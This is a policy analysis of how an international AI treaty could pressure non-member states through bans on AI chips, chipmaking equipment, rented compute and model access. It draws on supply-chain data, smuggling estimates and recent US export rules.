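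The later versions change who decides. The website draft has a fifteen-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the Security Council. In the fuller report and in MIRI's *Summary* of 2026, the council at first consists of the United States and China, which must agree on its decisions. A technical body tracks and approves transfers of chips and equipment, and either government can veto its actions. To join, a third country would have to trust both governments with its supply. Scher and colleagues expect the two to attract nearly all other states through their influence and benefits such as access to AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions held in reserve.

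### Other proposals from 2023 to 2026

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes starting with the United States, China and any other country that hosts advanced chip manufacturing. Export controls would restrict other states' access to high-end hardware, and states that joined could receive technical support. This is close to a threshold based on share of supply, which suits an export ban because every country that could undercut the ban would take part from the start.

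Another proposal would instead start with a coalition of middle powers, without either superpower. Its members would apply export controls to AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. Penalties would rise from targeted sanctions to embargoes to full economic isolation as an outsider did more dangerous research. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population.

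That threshold fits an import restriction better than an export ban. If spending on AI were proportional to GDP, a group that just met the threshold could close about a fifth of the world market to American developers, who would keep the rest, including the United States. The group's power over exports would depend on whether it included the few countries that make chips and chipmaking machines.

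In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht attributes the paper to Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, and calls it admirably honest about what the strategy would take. But he sees no way that the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. If he is right, the coalition would have to withstand American retaliation while it was still small, when retaliation is most likely to break it up.

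Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, drafted a full treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). It bans AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulates those above 10²¹, but it does not ban trade with non-parties. Miotti (2026) writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Persuasion, that members could use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation if anyone outside the treaty tried to develop superintelligence. A non-party that did not try would lose nothing, so these measures would give it no reason to join.

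### Which goods, and from what date

The ban has to define AI chips precisely enough for customs officers to identify them. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft covers chips designed mainly for AI and hardware that people could effectively repurpose for it, and leaves the details to an annex. Owners in member states could keep clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Such a cluster is worth about $500,000 by the draft's estimate. The draft has no similar allowance for non-parties, so a university there would face a presumption of denial when trying to buy even one chip. A small allowance would exempt such buyers but would also let smugglers collect chips in small lots.

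The MIRI clause covers the sale of chips but does not mention finished goods that contain them, such as phones, cars and servers. The treaty would need to cover servers, because exporters could otherwise ship AI chips inside them. The chemical convention solved a comparable problem by exempting retail packages, and an AI treaty could similarly exempt consumer devices.

The text should also cover repairs and know-how. A lithography machine that a non-party bought before the treaty still needs spare parts, software and visits from engineers, and refusing these would hurt the non-party sooner than refusing to sell it a new machine. The MIRI draft doesn't mention servicing, but it does forbid parties to share banned research with anyone, and that research could include advances in making AI chips. The ozone and chemical treaties both left gaps in their coverage of repairs and know-how.

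A long notice period gives a holdout time to join but also time to stockpile. Parties to MIRI's treaty would have 120 days to move their large clusters into declared sites, but the export clause has no delay of its own. MIRI's point about how long the goods last suggests setting separate dates for chips and chipmaking equipment. Chips that a holdout hoarded would be out of date within a few years, so the parties could announce a ban on them a year or two ahead. Hoarded equipment would go on making chips, so the ban on equipment should start at once.

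### Minimum membership and resale

MIRI's fifteen articles do not specify how many states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Barrett's argument for a minimum participation clause applies strongly here, but a threshold based on share of supply is hard to define because advanced chips depend on several bottlenecks. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need.

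If the Netherlands joined and no other country in the chip industry did, the parties would control the entire supply of ASML's machines but almost none of the supply of chips. They could keep a holdout from building new factories for the most advanced chips, but not from buying Nvidia's products. The clause should therefore set a threshold for the parties' share of supply at each bottleneck, and start the bans on equipment and chips separately. If one country controls nearly all the supply at a bottleneck, any sensible threshold gives it a veto over that part of the ban.

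Resale needs its own clause because chips sold legally to one party could be resold to a non-party. The MIRI draft treats every move of AI chips, at home or abroad, as a new transfer. Parties would have to notify the agency at least 14 days beforehand, and the agency could send observers. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a registry that gives each AI chip a unique identity number. Inspectors could then ask a data centre to show the chips it had bought, and could trace a missing one to its last declared owner.

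### Two ways to write a compliance exception

The Montreal Protocol allowed trade with a non-party if the parties found that it followed the rules. The wildlife and waste treaties contain similar exceptions, but different people make that judgment. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste shipments forbids parties to trade waste with non-parties (Article 4), but lets any party make a separate agreement with a non-party if its terms are no less environmentally sound than the convention's (Article 11). *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023) explains that no central body controls whether these agreements meet the standard, and considers this a weakness that lets states get around the treaty.

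The United States signed the Basel Convention in 1990 but has never ratified it. It still ships hazardous waste to Canada and Mexico under agreements with each of them, and trades waste with other rich countries under an OECD arrangement. Because its most important waste trade survived, staying out has done it little harm. If an AI treaty had a clause like Basel's Article 11, each chip-exporting country could negotiate its own terms with non-parties, and the countries with the most to sell would have the strongest incentive to call those terms equivalent to the treaty's.

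The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) requires permits for trade in listed plants and animals. Under Article X, a party may accept comparable documents issued by a non-party's authorities if the documents substantially meet the convention's requirements. Traders exploited this by routing illegal wildlife through non-parties, where they could get papers that made it look legal. In 1994 the parties decided to accept such documents only from non-parties that had told the secretariat, the convention's permanent staff, which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible. De Anzizu regards the secretariat's role as the main advantage CITES has over the Basel Convention.

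CITES offers the better model for AI, but its permits describe an item only at the time of trade, whereas a chip works for years and its owner can change its use overnight. The Stockholm Convention on persistent chemical pollutants requires more of non-parties. Each must send the exporting country a certificate every year, stating how it will use the chemical and committing to limit releases. The exporting country must forward the certificate to the secretariat within 60 days. A yearly certificate for chips would let parties stop further sales to a state that broke its commitments, but they could not recover the chips already there.

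Another option is to apply the test to each data centre instead of the state. *The Closing Window* (2026), a plan for keeping the option to restrain AI development, proposes tracking chip production so that only monitored data centres receive new chips. If the parties extended that rule to non-parties, a government could open one site to inspectors, fill it with imported chips and license nothing elsewhere, a loophole that buyers of reactors also had before 1992.

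A ban with no exceptions could harm the parties themselves. MIRI's presumption of denial applies to non-party states and to "entities outside a Party State". If no party's membership covered Taiwan, this wording would include TSMC, which makes most of the parties' advanced chips, and parties could not easily send it chipmaking machines. Beijing would say that China's membership covers Taiwan, and Taipei would reject that. An exception for jurisdictions that follow the rules would keep the treaty from depending on this dispute.

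### Who would judge a state that inspectors cannot enter

A non-party has no duty to admit inspectors, so whoever applied the exception might have to judge from outside. The MIRI draft encourages parties to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries, and lets the council ask non-parties for information. Satellites can find a large data centre from its buildings, power lines and heat, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. They would also miss small clusters.

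The best remaining evidence would come from intelligence agencies, mostly those of a few powerful states. The International Atomic Energy Agency has faced the same difficulty, and it began to consider information from national intelligence services after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear sites. According to Trager and colleagues, the agency kept its own ability to check this information and limited which staff could see it. Even so, a holdout could reasonably object if its supply of chips depended on secret reports from a rival.

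Each possible judge of whether a non-party qualifies for the exception has a weakness. Exporting governments would want to approve their customers, and a vote of all the parties would follow alliances, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did over India. The agency's staff would be more neutral but would have no evidence of their own. The simplest solution is to put the burden of proof on the applicant. A non-party that wanted the exception would have to invite the agency's inspectors and give them the same access as a party does. If it refused, the ban would apply without any finding that it had done wrong. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor firms for states that ask, and under that proposal the staff and methods would already exist.

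Few governments would choose this exception, because they would accept nearly all the duties of membership without getting a vote. It would mainly help places that cannot join, such as Taiwan, and governments that are willing to follow the rules but whose legislatures will not ratify the treaty. It would make no difference to a rival that refuses inspections on principle.

### Leaving the treaty

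The exit clause determines whether a state can join, buy chips and leave with them. *If Anyone Builds It* would require twelve months' notice, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year the departing state would have to send its large clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places the agency approved, or make them permanently unusable. Afterwards it would face the same presumption of denial as any other non-party. The text does not suspend the presumption of approval for chips during the notice period, but a drafter could easily add this.

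The rule also makes joining riskier. A state that built data centres as a member would lose them if it later left over a change to the treaty, such as the council lowering the training limits by majority vote. A cautious government might prefer to stay outside the treaty, buy fewer chips and keep them. If a departing state refused to hand over its machines, the parties could respond only with the trade ban, which it had already decided to accept, and whatever force they were willing to use. A milder clause could let a departing state keep the chips it had bought but end sales and repairs from the day it gave notice. Its existing chips would then become less useful over the next few years.

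## How much would a state lose if it could not buy AI chips?

A state loses from a chip ban only what it cannot replace. In the inequality from the free-rider discussion, s(1 − r)V > C, r is the share of the banned goods that a holdout can replace. For a state that imports all its AI chips, r is probably low unless it can rent computing power abroad. China's r is lower than the success of Chinese chips at home might suggest. But US export controls already block most of the chips China would want to buy, so a treaty ban would add little to its losses.

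### Who controls each step

AI chips come from a chain of specialised firms. Nvidia and a few others design the processor, using software from a handful of suppliers. TSMC uses lithography machines to print the design onto silicon wafers with light. Other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. All the shares below except the one for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's bottlenecks.

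| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| AI processors | Nvidia, about 86% |
| Making the most advanced processors | Taiwan, 92% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) and Micron (United States), nearly all |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), all |
| All chip-making equipment | Five firms, 70% |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms, 90% |
| Design software | Three firms, 74% |

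Some of these figures are old. Taiwan's share dates from 2021, although Scher and colleagues give a similar figure for TSMC. Nvidia's share may have fallen as Google has expanded production of its own processors, called TPUs. Epoch AI, which measures AI computing power, reports in *AI chips* that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of two million Nvidia H100s, a chip launched in 2022, which was twice the total for the previous quarter. A shift from Nvidia's processors to Google's matters little for a treaty ban, because American companies design both and TSMC makes both.

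A state with talented chip designers but no advanced factories depends on this chain as much as any other importer. Under a US rule in force since 19 November 2026, manufacturers need a licence to ship certain advanced chips unless the United States has approved or authorised the designer. The law firm Holland & Knight notes in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, and it expects immediate disruption for any not already approved.

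### Why a ban on equipment lasts longer

A ban on AI chips would quickly shrink a holdout's share of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows roughly 2.5 times a year. If the world's total stock grows at the same pace, a state that stops buying will have 40% of its original share after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. Any chips that get past the ban also become a smaller share of the total each year, which limits the harm they do.

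The state could escape a chip ban by building its own factories, but a ban on chipmaking equipment would make that much harder. Chinese manufacturers, for example, can't buy EUV machines, so they make their best chips with older lithography. Epoch AI finds that Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, is stuck with 5–7 nanometre-class manufacturing processes. For each gigabyte of memory, Nvidia's chips delivered nearly three times as much computing power as Huawei's in 2026, and Epoch AI expects them to deliver nine times as much in 2028. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip made this way will not arrive until 2030.

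An equipment ban can't remove machines that a holdout already owns. China, for example, still makes chips on equipment it bought before the controls tightened. The ban also puts no immediate pressure on states that have no chip factories and don't plan to build any. Most states are in this position, so nearly all the pressure on them would have to come from the chip ban.

### Making chips at home

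China is the only country outside the American-led supply chain that makes AI chips in large numbers. Before the United States restricted sales in 2022, Nvidia supplied 90% of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia there, based on rated speeds that may not match real performance, and attributes the change to a pause in official Nvidia exports.

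Huawei leads the Chinese market, but it may not be able to fill the gap Nvidia left. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts the production capacity of Chinese firms such as Huawei at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and projects that it will fall to 2.2% in 2027 because Nvidia is growing faster. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable HBM in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's, which implies about 1% without the smuggled memory.

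The paper on Nvidia's chips nevertheless doubts that export controls will hold China back for long, because Chinese memory makers already produce HBM2, an older generation of the memory, and had announced plans to ship HBM3 by 2026. Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink, from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's processors are improving too, so better Chinese memory alone won't close the gap. I would not treat either forecast as precise, but in both, Huawei still makes only a few percent of what Nvidia does in 2027 or 2028.

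Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. It has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

Chip quality matters most for training. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre to run its models, but Chinese frontier laboratories still rely largely on Nvidia for training, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. A holdout with chips like Huawei's could therefore keep hospitals and banks supplied with AI services more easily than it could keep a frontier developer competitive. This makes a chip ban useful for stopping leakage, but weakens the pressure on a government that mostly cares about ordinary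 users.

Other holdouts would probably get little help from China for now. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says the company has no plans to export AI chips on a large scale because demand at home exceeds supply, though countries with urgent needs might get limited amounts (Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*). Huawei has also explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt, and Beijing backs a campaign to sell Chinese technology abroad. If the Chinese government wanted to break a treaty ban, it could tell Huawei to supply a few holdouts ahead of Chinese customers. Small states need so few chips that this wouldn't reduce China's own supply much.

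### Smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. First, it added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as missing or diverted on their way to legal buyers, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About 90% of these come from two cases: the American prosecution of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and press reports about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Neither set of allegations had been proven in court. Epoch AI lowered the total to allow for false or overstated claims, then raised it to about 530,000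 on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling.

The second method started from the Chinese market, where reselling restricted chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors that journalists had found by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave about 700,000 chips.

The answer depends heavily on the detection rate, which is a guess based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The two methods agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on press reports and may count some of the same chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's 169,000. This is weak confirmation, since Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from the CNAS study.

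Customs records provide a separate check on the scale of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Smuggled chips are a poor substitute for legal ones. They can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a buyer who turns to smugglers still loses part of what the chip is worth to them. Smugglers have already moved about 3% of the world's AI computing power into China, so they could supply all the chips a small state outside the treaty needs. But a hospital or a bank is likely to want a warranty and a supplier it can sue. A treaty would also require member countries along the smuggling routes to police resales, whereas US controls depend on those countries'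 willingness to help.

### Chips already owned and computing rented abroad

A holdout would keep the chips it had bought before the ban. As the growth figures above show, these would quickly become less useful for matching the frontier, but the holdout could still use them to answer customers' questions and train large models. At 40% of full speed, a centre the size of Horinger could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP licensing threshold of Trager and colleagues in under nine hours. A chip ban could therefore push a holdout off the frontier within two years, but the holdout could continue for much longer to train models that would need a licence under the treaty.

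Renting computing power abroad could replace far more of a state's lost supply than smuggling could. The only available estimate of how much Chinese companies rent, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, ranges from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure is about as much as Epoch AI thinks smugglers have brought into China, and the upper one is nearly half of all the AI computing power sold since 2022. The estimate is based on what cloud companies could rent out after supplying American laboratories, rather than on evidence of actual contracts, and the post's main conclusion is that nobody outside the companies knows the real amount.

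Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed this kind of renting. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives companies from China and other states under US arms embargoes more computing power than about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The limit applies across linked sites, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting its chips between buildings. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad if the operator later starts renting them to these customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

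Operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the law presumes that the exporter knows it needs a licence. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt, so social media companies can keep renting it. The Commerce Department will decide applications case by case and has not said what factors it will consider, so it is too early to tell how much renting will stop.

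### The Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

The closest thing so far to a non-party ban on chips was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most other countries were allowed around 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A government could double this limit by signing an agreement with Washington to align its export controls and technology security, and individual companies could get much more if they met security standards.

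The rule resembled a treaty ban in that a buyer's government could improve its access by accepting obligations. But those obligations concerned the security of chips and the models trained on them, and did not require governments to license AI developers at home. The United States could also change the terms alone.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry, partners and allies had all protested. Nobody can know how many governments would have signed an agreement had the rule been enforced, but the episode supports the worry that exporters' objections can end a ban before the states it targets give in.

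The administration replaced the rule with separate deals. The United Arab Emirates has changed its behaviour the most to obtain chips. In late 2023 G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the government, said it would phase out Chinese hardware to satisfy its American partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the following April, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments. Under a framework signed in May 2025, the United States approved chip sales to the UAE government and certain companies on condition that the UAE commit to matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

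In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE to a more favourable group of countries. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists who may now receive advanced chips there without a licence: government agencies, eight American technology companies and, for 270 days, G42 and its subsidiary Core42. After that, the two must become "U.S. companies" or apply again. Other buyers need a licence, which the Commerce Department will presumptively approve.

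The UAE case shows that access to chips can influence a government's choice of suppliers, its investments and its policing of resales. The United States did not ask the UAE to license frontier AI development in return, so the case doesn't show that a government would agree to that. The bargain also involved more than chips. Washington cited the two countries' military partnership, including the UAE's support for the American operation Epic Fury, as a reason for the upgrade. Most potential holdouts could not offer anything similar.

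In November 2025 the Commerce Department similarly allowed Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips if it met security and reporting requirements. These conditions also concerned where the chips went and who could use them.

Malaysia had less success. In early November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. About a week later the United States added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries that need a licence for advanced chips, because buyers there might pass chips on to China. Malaysia's announcement probably came too late to affect the decision, but the outcome gives other governments little reason to expect that similar reforms will be rewarded.

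This rule took effect on 19 November and formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule. Sales of advanced chips to about 45 countries now need a licence, whoever the buyer is, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). In the five newly added countries, companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

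As of December 2026, the rule sets no standard that a government on the list could meet to restore open trade, such as passing a particular law. Under the plan by Trager and colleagues, a certificate would restore it. The rule creates pressure to stop resales to China but offers no clear bargain, so the response of any of the five countries isn't a good test of what a treaty could achieve.

### States that are already cut off

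A state that already cannot buy the best chips would look at what joining could restore. In the inequality, this means multiplying the left-hand side by p, the chance that joining would actually bring the chips back:

p · s(1 − r)V > C

For an importer that trades freely today, p is close to 1, because export licences for its chips were never in question and joining keeps them. For China, p depends on whether the United States would end controls it imposed for its own reasons. If p is zero, China gains no chips by joining, however harsh the treaty's ban is.

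The events of 2026 are a rough test of how China responds to an offer of restored supply. In January the United States began to judge applications to sell H200s to China case by case, having previously presumed it would refuse them. The H200 has about the same computing power as the H100 but more memory. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports to China could not exceed half the number that American customers bought, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Chips that passed through the United States also faced a 25% tariff. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

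Beijing then held up the imports itself, issuing import licences case by case. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 each. By November, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Those chips have nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

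On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China but did not explain why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products there in the previous quarter. The United States has never approved sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China, and the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's current best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

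China had done much the same a year earlier. It had imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US controls, before Washington required a licence for it in April 2025. When Washington relented in July, China restricted imports.

One explanation is that the Chinese government values independence from American suppliers more than the chips. If so, V, the value of the banned goods, is lower for the government than for the companies that ordered them, and an offer to restore supply would have little influence. Another is that the offer was bad, since it covered an older chip, carried a tariff and could end whenever Washington chose. A treaty might offer newer chips on terms that one government could not change alone. The evidence fits both explanations, and I suspect both are partly true.

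The size of the offer makes the first explanation hard to dismiss. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper that argues for keeping the controls, estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This gain is also the main obstacle to a better offer, because the more chips the parties promise to a rival, the more they give up of the advantage that made some of them want export controls.

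### The inequality for two kinds of state

Shares of the world's AI computing power give a rough value of r for China. Huawei's output may be worth about 2% of the total, smuggling about 3% and rented computing at least another 3%. According to Epoch AI, China has received about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, including its own chips and those it could buy legally, while 72% went to the United States. If China would have bought 20% without controls, it could replace a quarter of what a complete ban took away if it couldn't rent abroad, and 40% if it could. If it would have bought only 15%, these figures rise to about a third and about half. The calculation mixes yearly output with accumulated stocks, so it gives only an order of magnitude. At the upper estimate for renting, China could replace everything.

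For a state that imports all its chips, we assume r is 0.2 if the ban also covers renting, which allows for some smuggling and a few chips from Huawei. If renting remains legal, r could be 0.7 or more, because a small state's needs are tiny compared with what cloud companies offer. Both values are assumptions, not estimates. The table shows what staying out of the treaty would cost for every $10 billion that the chips are worth to the state each year. It uses an s of 0.95 throughout, which assumes that the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the other main suppliers all belong to the treaty.

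| State | Can it rent abroad? | r | Loss from staying out ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on imports | No | 0.2 | 7.6 |
| Depends on imports | Yes | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Has its own chip industry | No | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Has its own chip industry | Yes | 0.4 | 5.7 |

At the earlier example's $3 billion cost of joining, the import-dependent state would join if the ban covered renting and would narrowly choose to stay out if it did not. For this state, whether the treaty closes the rental market matters more than any plausible amount of smuggling. Its loss would also grow gradually, because the chips it already owned would meet most of its needs in the first year.

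The state with its own chip industry loses almost as much in this estimate, because that industry is still small compared with its needs. The loss would shrink if Chinese manufacturers caught up, and at an r of 0.7 it would be $2.9 billion, the same as for the importer that can rent. Joining would probably also cost a government with its own frontier developers far more than $3 billion.

Even if joining cost China only $3 billion for every $10 billion of chips, it would need to believe there was at least a 42% chance that membership would restore its supply. If its companies could still rent computing abroad, that chance would have to be at least 53%. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the United States restricted sales of one chip to China, allowed them again, approved a better chip and then tightened the rules on renting. After those changes, China would want more than a promise from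 Washington before it counted on the chips.

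## Can a state be cut off from AI models?

If a hospital in a non-party cannot buy AI chips, it can still pay a foreign company for access to a model over the internet. Ordinary users would therefore lose much less from a chip ban than estimated if the parties kept selling model access. Customers could use a model through the developer's online service, on chips rented from a cloud provider, or by obtaining the weights and running it themselves. A ban on model access would have to close each channel separately, because different companies control them and know different things about their customers.

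### Online services

With an online service, the model stays on the developer's machines and only the answers reach the customer. The developer can refuse a customer at any time, so online access is the easiest channel to close. Some developers already refuse whole countries. In July 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began blocking software connections to its models from China and other places it does not serve. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its own restrictions to any company more than half owned by firms from such places, wherever it operates.

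In June 2026, the American government barred every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without giving the company time to prepare a way to check nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it shut out everyone, including Americans. A treaty ban could avoid this problem by applying to where customers live or do business, which is easier to check than citizenship, and by giving developers a few months' notice.

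Even a well-prepared developer often does not know who ends up using its model. Many companies build models into their own products and internal tools, and National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that export controls can cover these indirect uses too. Large cloud companies also resell access. Each of these intermediaries would have to check its own customers. A company in a non-party could also buy access through a subsidiary in a member state, and an ownership rule would catch this only if the developer could identify the real owner.

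A rival developer could also use the service to copy the model's behaviour, by collecting many of its answers and training another model to imitate them. This method is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The rival still needs chips for training, and the copy is usually weaker than the original. But if the rival publishes the copy's weights, users in every non-party can download them.

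### Rented computing

A cloud customer can run any software on the chips it rents, including a model it has trained or downloaded. The US government previously did not restrict such rentals because, according to earlier advice quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a provider of computing power ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links Chinese companies' use of rented chips to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as importers of AI chips, with all four regularly listed among the ten largest.

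The US rule of November 2026 makes both the exporter and the data centre's operator responsible for checking the customer. According to National Law Review, the exporter must keep records of how a foreign data centre vets its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country indirectly owns or controls them. WilmerHale says the check may have to go beyond the direct customer, because a permitted company could rent the chips and train a model for a restricted one.

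A treaty could not simply copy the American threshold of about 750 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed, that many chips would reach the example licensing threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. A customer could also exceed the limit by renting from several unconnected operators, without any of them knowing. The data-centre licence in the 2023 design would work better because operators would have to report every customer that trains a frontier model.

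It is also unclear whether the US government has the legal power to control chip rentals. It says its 2023 rules already barred many of them, which surprised companies that had rented out chips openly for years. It had also asked Congress to pass a law, the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but by mid-November the Senate had not, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. A milder bill, introduced by two members of Congress in June, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). An AI treaty should mention remote use explicitly, because a ban on only the "export" or "supply" of chips would invite the same dispute.

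Checks are weakest when the chips are already inside the restricted country. Under the January 2026 rule on H200 sales, a Chinese buyer has to screen anyone to whom it gives remote access, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule relies on a company under Beijing's authority to enforce an American blacklist, and the exporter would struggle to find out whether it did.

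### Copies of the weights

Whoever holds a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission and can train it further. Customs officers could do little to stop the weights from crossing a border, because the file fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a network. The developer and any cloud company that stores a copy would have to prevent theft and vet everyone with access. A single failure could give a whole country the model, and the treaty's parties could not take the copy back.

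The United States' Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced controls on exporting the weights of closed models, those whose developers do not publish them (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). The controls started at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the example threshold of Trager and colleagues, and exempted models whose weights anyone could download. The government dropped these controls along with most of the rule, as Morrison Foerster reports, but the June order shows that it can still restrict a particular model.

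A treaty would also have to decide where developers may store weights. After the June cut-off, Austria urged the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). If a developer served a non-party from data centres in that country, its government could seize a working copy of the model when the ban began. The parties would therefore need to keep the weights of restricted models on their own territory and serve outsiders from there.

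### Restricted releases and the governments that wanted access

Developers already withhold some of their most capable systems from most customers. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix security flaws. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers because the US government asked it to, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI later restricted the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra.

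Foreign governments had little influence over the June restrictions. A European Commission spokesperson said such measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but British users lost access with everyone else. No government seems to have offered to regulate its own developers in return for access, and Washington does not seem to have asked any to do so.

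The cut-off ended because Anthropic agreed to share information about misuse quickly, provide computing power for joint research and let US officials test powerful models before release. It also added a filter that it says blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique that had alarmed the government. Washington let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls altogether, and Anthropic was still discussing access for foreign partners with the government. The governments whose citizens had lost access could do nothing themselves to get it back, whereas under a treaty ban they could join the treaty.

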